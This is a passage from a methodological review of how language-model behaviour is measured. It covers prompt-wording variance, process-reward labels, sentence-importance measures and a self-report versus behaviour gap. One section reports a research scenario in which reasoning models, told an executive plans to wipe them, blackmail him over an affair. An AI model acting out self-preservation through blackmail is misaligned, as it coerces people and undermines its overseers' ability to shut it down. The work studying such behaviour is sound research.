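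Researchers disagree about whether to treat the choice of model as random error. Boustanifar and Mansouri treat their seven models as a sample from a wider population when calculating their figures for levels. Messing treats judges as a fixed choice, because researchers select them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to all possible judges. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, also describes differences between models as systematic. For exposure scores, treating the models as a fixed choice seems more sensible. The average of three models whose levels differ so widely depends on which three the researcher picked, so it is better to report each model's result separately.

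### Repeated runs and reworded prompts in a test of risk

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured stability across runs and across prompt changes in the same experiment. The model chose between a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units of play money) and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They offered each of the eleven payments 50 times at temperature 1.0. They then used the choices to estimate the certainty equivalent, the payment at which the model is indifferent between the two options.

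The sampling score is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. The perturbation scores are the largest differences between versions of the task that ought to be equivalent. For four frontier models, these versions changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the payments appeared together or separately. Another 37 versions rewrote the prompt, and 31 added a sentence that should not matter. For these two sets, the score covers only the 80% of versions that agreed most closely. All figures are in tokens, and higher values mean less stability.

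| What varies | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Rewrites | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues write that Claude Opus 5 is "substantially more stable" than the other three, but by their own definitions it is the least stable on every measure.

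Opus 5's sensitivity to rewrites may be mostly noise, depending on what the 0.312 describes. The largest difference among many estimates grows with noise even if the versions are equivalent. If 0.312 is the standard error of each version's estimate, chance alone would produce a rewrite score of 0.7 to 0.8, close to the observed 0.860. If it is the spread of single runs, averaging 50 of them would reduce the chance contribution to about 0.1. The effect of showing the payments together or separately is harder to attribute to noise, since 1.459 would be more than three standard errors even in the first case.

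To study the trend over time, the researchers tested 15 OpenAI models in three sizes, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. They used the variations in format, order and presentation, with and without a request to reason first. Spread across runs fell with almost every generation. Spread across versions also fell overall, though the small GPT-5.4 models gave irregular results. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones of the same generation.

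Over the same period, the models came closer to choosing by expected value. The full-size model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the guaranteed payments rise in whole tokens, so a model that prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 9 tokens but takes a guaranteed 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value, which does not depend on the question's wording. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when the format made the calculation easier, which supports this explanation.

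If they are right, stability on this task may not extend to tasks where the model chooses differently. When the researchers changed the stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk when the average was $10 million. In realistic scenarios, choices were least stable when nothing in the prompt settled whether the model should maximise a quantity or be cautious. Choices hardly changed when a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, even though the models were far from risk-neutral in those cases.

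### Is sensitivity to wording an error?

*The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which studies personality questionnaires answered by language models, counts any shift caused by irrelevant parts of the prompt as measurement error. One could instead consider such a shift a real property of the model. In the refusal example, the question-by-wording effects recur in every new set of samples, so they are not sampling noise.

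A company that always uses the same prompt needs to know how the model behaves with that prompt, so it is better off sampling only that wording. In the example, 200 samples of the company's own wording would give rates that correlate at 0.98 with the true rates under that wording. Spreading the samples over ten wordings, including the company's, would lower the correlation to 0.71.

Rewording a question may also change its meaning. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, expect a good model to respond consistently to prompts with the same meaning and differently to prompts with different intents. Researchers have to decide which prompts have the same meaning, and that decision can determine the result. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Messing excluded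 that prompt, but counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Some of the instability that Mikaelson and colleagues found in realistic scenarios came from adding "your goal is to maximize X", and a model that changes its choice when that sentence is added may just be following instructions.

An experiment cannot support a label that claims more than the experiment tested. For example, 200 samples of one wording cannot support the label "The model usually refuses this request", because it implies that the wording matters little. The labels used by Du and colleagues are narrower, since each describes the effect of one exact sentence after one exact text. To support a general claim, such as that self-checks of a certain kind matter, they would need to test reworded sentences.

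Researchers who consider wording effects real can measure them, but they need to allocate samples differently. Ten wordings with 20 samples each work well for comparing questions. In the example, however, the difference between two particular wordings of one question has a true variance of 0.020 and an equal sampling variance, so its reliability is only 0.50. Raising the reliability to 0.83 would take 100 samples of each wording.

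## Comparing repeatable labels with an outside standard

A label can stay the same across fresh samples and new wordings and still be false. Resampling tests reliability but not validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. To test validity, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as judgments from people who have checked the mathematics, or a record of a model's behavior to compare with its self-description.

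### The any-success rule

Process reward models grade reasoning step by step. They learn from large numbers of steps labelled correct or incorrect. Because human labels are expensive, developers often sample several rollouts after each step from a model called the completer, and label the step correct if any rollout reaches the right answer.

The rule labels a step sound if any rollout from it reaches the right answer, but models often notice and repair their mistakes. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, giving the step the wrong label, is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Two separate sets of eight will agree on the label 72% of the time. Using 16 rollouts per set raises agreement to 95%, but it also raises each set's chance of giving the wrong label to 97%.

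The rule can also fail in the other direction, because on a hard problem the completer may succeed from a sound step only 5% of the time.

| Rollouts | Wrong step with 20% recovery: chance of the label "correct" | Sound step with 5% success: chance of the label "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | 83% | 66% |
| 16 | 97% | 44% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 4% |

If the required number of successes is fixed, extra rollouts make it less likely that a sound step is rejected but more likely that a wrong step passes. Requiring more successes has the opposite effect. No threshold can separate a wrong step from a sound one with the same underlying success rate. For example, if both have a 20% success rate and at least four of eight rollouts must succeed, each step passes 6% of the time.

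The count correctly estimates the value of the partial response for this completer and would be a valid label for that value, but it is a mistake to treat it as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

### How the labels compare with human judgement

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on steps from PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions that people had labelled step by step. They used seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The automatic labels matched the human ones on 61.0–66.5% of steps. Giving every step the more common label could have done nearly as well, since the published scores imply that this label applied to 50–59% of steps. Larger completers were no better. The 32-billion-parameter model matched 63.1% of the human labels, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model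 specialised in mathematics matched 65.5%. Xie and colleagues also report that the disagreement persisted whatever the number of rollouts.

The errors depend on how often the completer solves the question. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran four completers on 3,400 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first error in each solution. It ran eight rollouts from each step and took the first step from which none succeeded as the apparent error. Apparent errors that came too early were mostly on questions the completer rarely solved, where it could not finish even from sound steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong completer, those that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, probably because it repaired the mistakes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the late ones were spread more evenly. Two completers can therefore consistently give the same step opposite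 labels.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger dataset of problems with images, containing 3.17 million steps and 16 rollouts per step. The any-success rule marked only 3.57% of the steps as errors. The true share is probably higher, because with 16 rollouts, even a wrong step from which 5% of rollouts recover has a 56% chance of being marked correct.

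Li and colleagues also trained graders on different quarters of the data. One quarter contained the responses with the lowest average success rates, and another favoured responses with both correct and incorrect labels. The two quarters had similar shares of error labels (12.6% and 11.0%), but the grader trained on the second did better when tested against human labels. Li and colleagues attribute the first grader's weaker performance to steps that count as correct after only a few successes in 16 attempts. This evidence is indirect, since the two quarters probably differ in other ways too.

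### What the corrections achieve

The first correction by Xie and colleagues targets recovered mistakes. A language model reads each successful rollout and discards the success if a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the completer and the judge, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

This filter can only change labels from "correct" to "incorrect", and some of those changes are mistakes. With the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter completer and a judge of the same size, agreement rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. The published scores imply that the filter fixed about 13 of every 100 labels and introduced errors in about six.

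Their second correction addresses the remaining errors during training. They train a grader, and if a label differs from the grader's score by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with that score. Then they train again. They repeat this three times with a smaller threshold each time. The procedure could reinforce the grader's mistakes, so the test against human labels is essential. In one example, a response treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The grader trained on raw labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the grader trained with both corrections gave it 35.8.

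Ding and colleagues do not use a separate judge. They keep mainly questions that the completer usually solves, and use soft labels near the apparent first error. Each soft label is the completer's success rate from that step divided by its success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. A strong model that solves the question 80% of the time and succeeds from the step 20% of the time gives a label of 0.25, as does a weaker model with rates of 40% and 10%. The division makes the labels comparable only if the two models' success rates differ by the same factor at both points, which fails if the stronger model is much better at repairing mistakes.

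Both papers tested their graders on ProcessBench. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how often the grader finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it passes a correct one. The table gives the average score over four sets of problems and the two percentages for OlympiadBench, one of the harder sets. Math-Shepherd is an earlier dataset with automatic labels.

| Labels used for training | Average score | OlympiadBench: first errors found | OlympiadBench: correct solutions passed |
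|---|---|---|---|
| Any success in eight (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| The same, filtered by a judge | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| The same, filtered and relabelled | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| SCAN | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

Graders trained on either set of corrected labels score slightly higher on average than the grader trained on human labels, largely because of their results on GSM8K, the easiest set. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, they wrongly reject about 40% and 52% of correct solutions, compared with about 13% for the grader trained on human labels. One possible cause is that some sound steps are still labeled "incorrect" in the training data.

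Ding and colleagues highlight an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but the 19.9 comes from a model that they only prompted to act as a judge. The 28.9 for Math-Shepherd is a closer comparison, although that dataset also differs in its questions and completers.

A grader can also be tested by having it choose among several answers. Xie and colleagues had theirs pick the best of eight responses by a 14-billion-parameter model. The grader trained on raw labels reached 71.5% accuracy, below the 72.7% from a single response at temperature zero. The fully corrected grader reached 75.9%, but taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%.

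Li and colleagues leave the labels unchanged and select responses that mix correct and incorrect steps and in which the steps marked correct have high success rates. A grader trained on a tenth of the data, selected this way, was as good as one trained on all of it. However, it was only 4.1% better, in relative terms, than a grader trained on a random tenth, so most of the reduction in data was possible because the dataset is redundant.

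### Rival definitions of an important step

People can check whether a step is correct, but no answer key says how much it matters. Advantage, the change in the chance of a chosen outcome when a step joins the text, is one definition of importance. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead measure how far a sentence shifts the whole distribution of final answers. They run 100 rollouts with the sentence and 100 from just before it, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

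D = Σ P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)]

Here P(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. D is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike advantage, D reflects changes in every answer's share but not their direction. A sentence that moves 40% of rollouts from one wrong answer to another has zero advantage towards the correct answer but a large D.

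The definitions also differ in what they compare the sentence with. Advantage uses whatever the model would have written next, which may be the same idea in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore define counterfactual importance using only rollouts whose next sentence has a different meaning, as judged by sentence-similarity software. The model may still state the idea later in those rollouts, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) keeps only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

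These choices can reverse a ranking. For example, a response might have two steps, X and Y. The model states X immediately in 60% of rollouts and later in 90% of the others. It succeeds 80% of the time if X appears anywhere and 10% if it never does. Y is a lucky choice that the model makes in only 5% of rollouts and never gets to later in the others. It succeeds 80% of the time with Y and 64% without it. The table shows how much each step raises the success rate.

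| Compared with | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the model writes next (advantage) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| A different next sentence | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Rollouts in which the idea never appears | 0.70 | 0.16 |

With enough rollouts, every number in the table would replicate, but the two measures would still rank X and Y differently. Y matters more when measured by advantage, while X matters far more when measured by removing the idea completely. Advantage is better for finding where the response could have gone differently, and full removal is better for finding which ideas the solution depends on.

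Bogdan and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind when a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, reasoning that each of the five digits takes four bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of rollouts that reached 19 rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the response and demands an immediate answer, did not detect the importance of this sentence because the model had made a good plan but had not yet carried it out.

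The same difference appeared across 20 responses to ten mathematics problems. Calculations looked most important when Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer, but planning and backtracking sentences did when they let the model continue. They also found that the resampling results correlated at only about 0.20 with results from a method that blocks the model's attention to a sentence and measures the effect on later ones. Measurement noise could explain part of the low correlation, but estimating how much would require knowing the reliability of both measures.

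Macar and colleagues applied the stricter definition to a safety question. In their fictional scenario, an AI agent learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The researchers took 20 responses ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. With single removal, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With full removal, planning sentences looked more important than other types, while statements about self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes are equally likely, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts, so the self-preservation values are compatible with no effect.

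The low figure for self-preservation is more convincing than the high one for planning. A response that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive will seldom end in blackmail, so part of the planning effect follows almost by definition. Keeping only rollouts in which an idea never returns also selects rollouts that took a different path for other reasons. Macar and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a cause, because the model's internal computation may not match what it writes.

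### What models say about themselves

Questionnaires separate reliability from validity more cleanly, because researchers can compare a model's answers with its behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times at temperature 1.0, each time in a new conversation.

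Contreras used the first 15 runs to select 100 questions and group them into five scales, and the other 15 to check the result. Cronbach's alpha, a reliability measure of how closely the questions on a scale agree with one another, was at least 0.93 for the scales on the first half and 0.931–0.972 on the second. The selection therefore held up almost perfectly, but the test was easy because averages over 15 runs contain little sampling noise and both halves used the same models and wording.

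For the comparison with behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave the models a chance to show these habits, and collected five responses to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | First column corrected for noise | Human and AI ratings |
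|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this low correlation, because their reliabilities would allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 and they agreed with the AI ratings at 0.51 on average. Even for guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings, self-report and human ratings were not positively related. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

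The results for single scales are much less certain, because there are only 25 models and some are closely related. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even the apparent exception could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), whereas human ratings predicted it moderately well (0.44).

The choice of outside standard affected the result for responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. Self-report correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale was valid. The difference between the two correlations is statistically significant in a single test (p = 0.04), without correction for multiple comparisons. The models answering the questionnaire and the models judging the responses may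 share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which could explain the difference.

Self-reports also depended on the form of the question. Contreras included some items that described a situation and offered four possible actions. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the rating-scale items for the same traits (correlation −0.07). The rating-scale answers are therefore stable in the narrow sense but not across formats, and the rating-scale format may explain part of the gap between self-report and behaviour.
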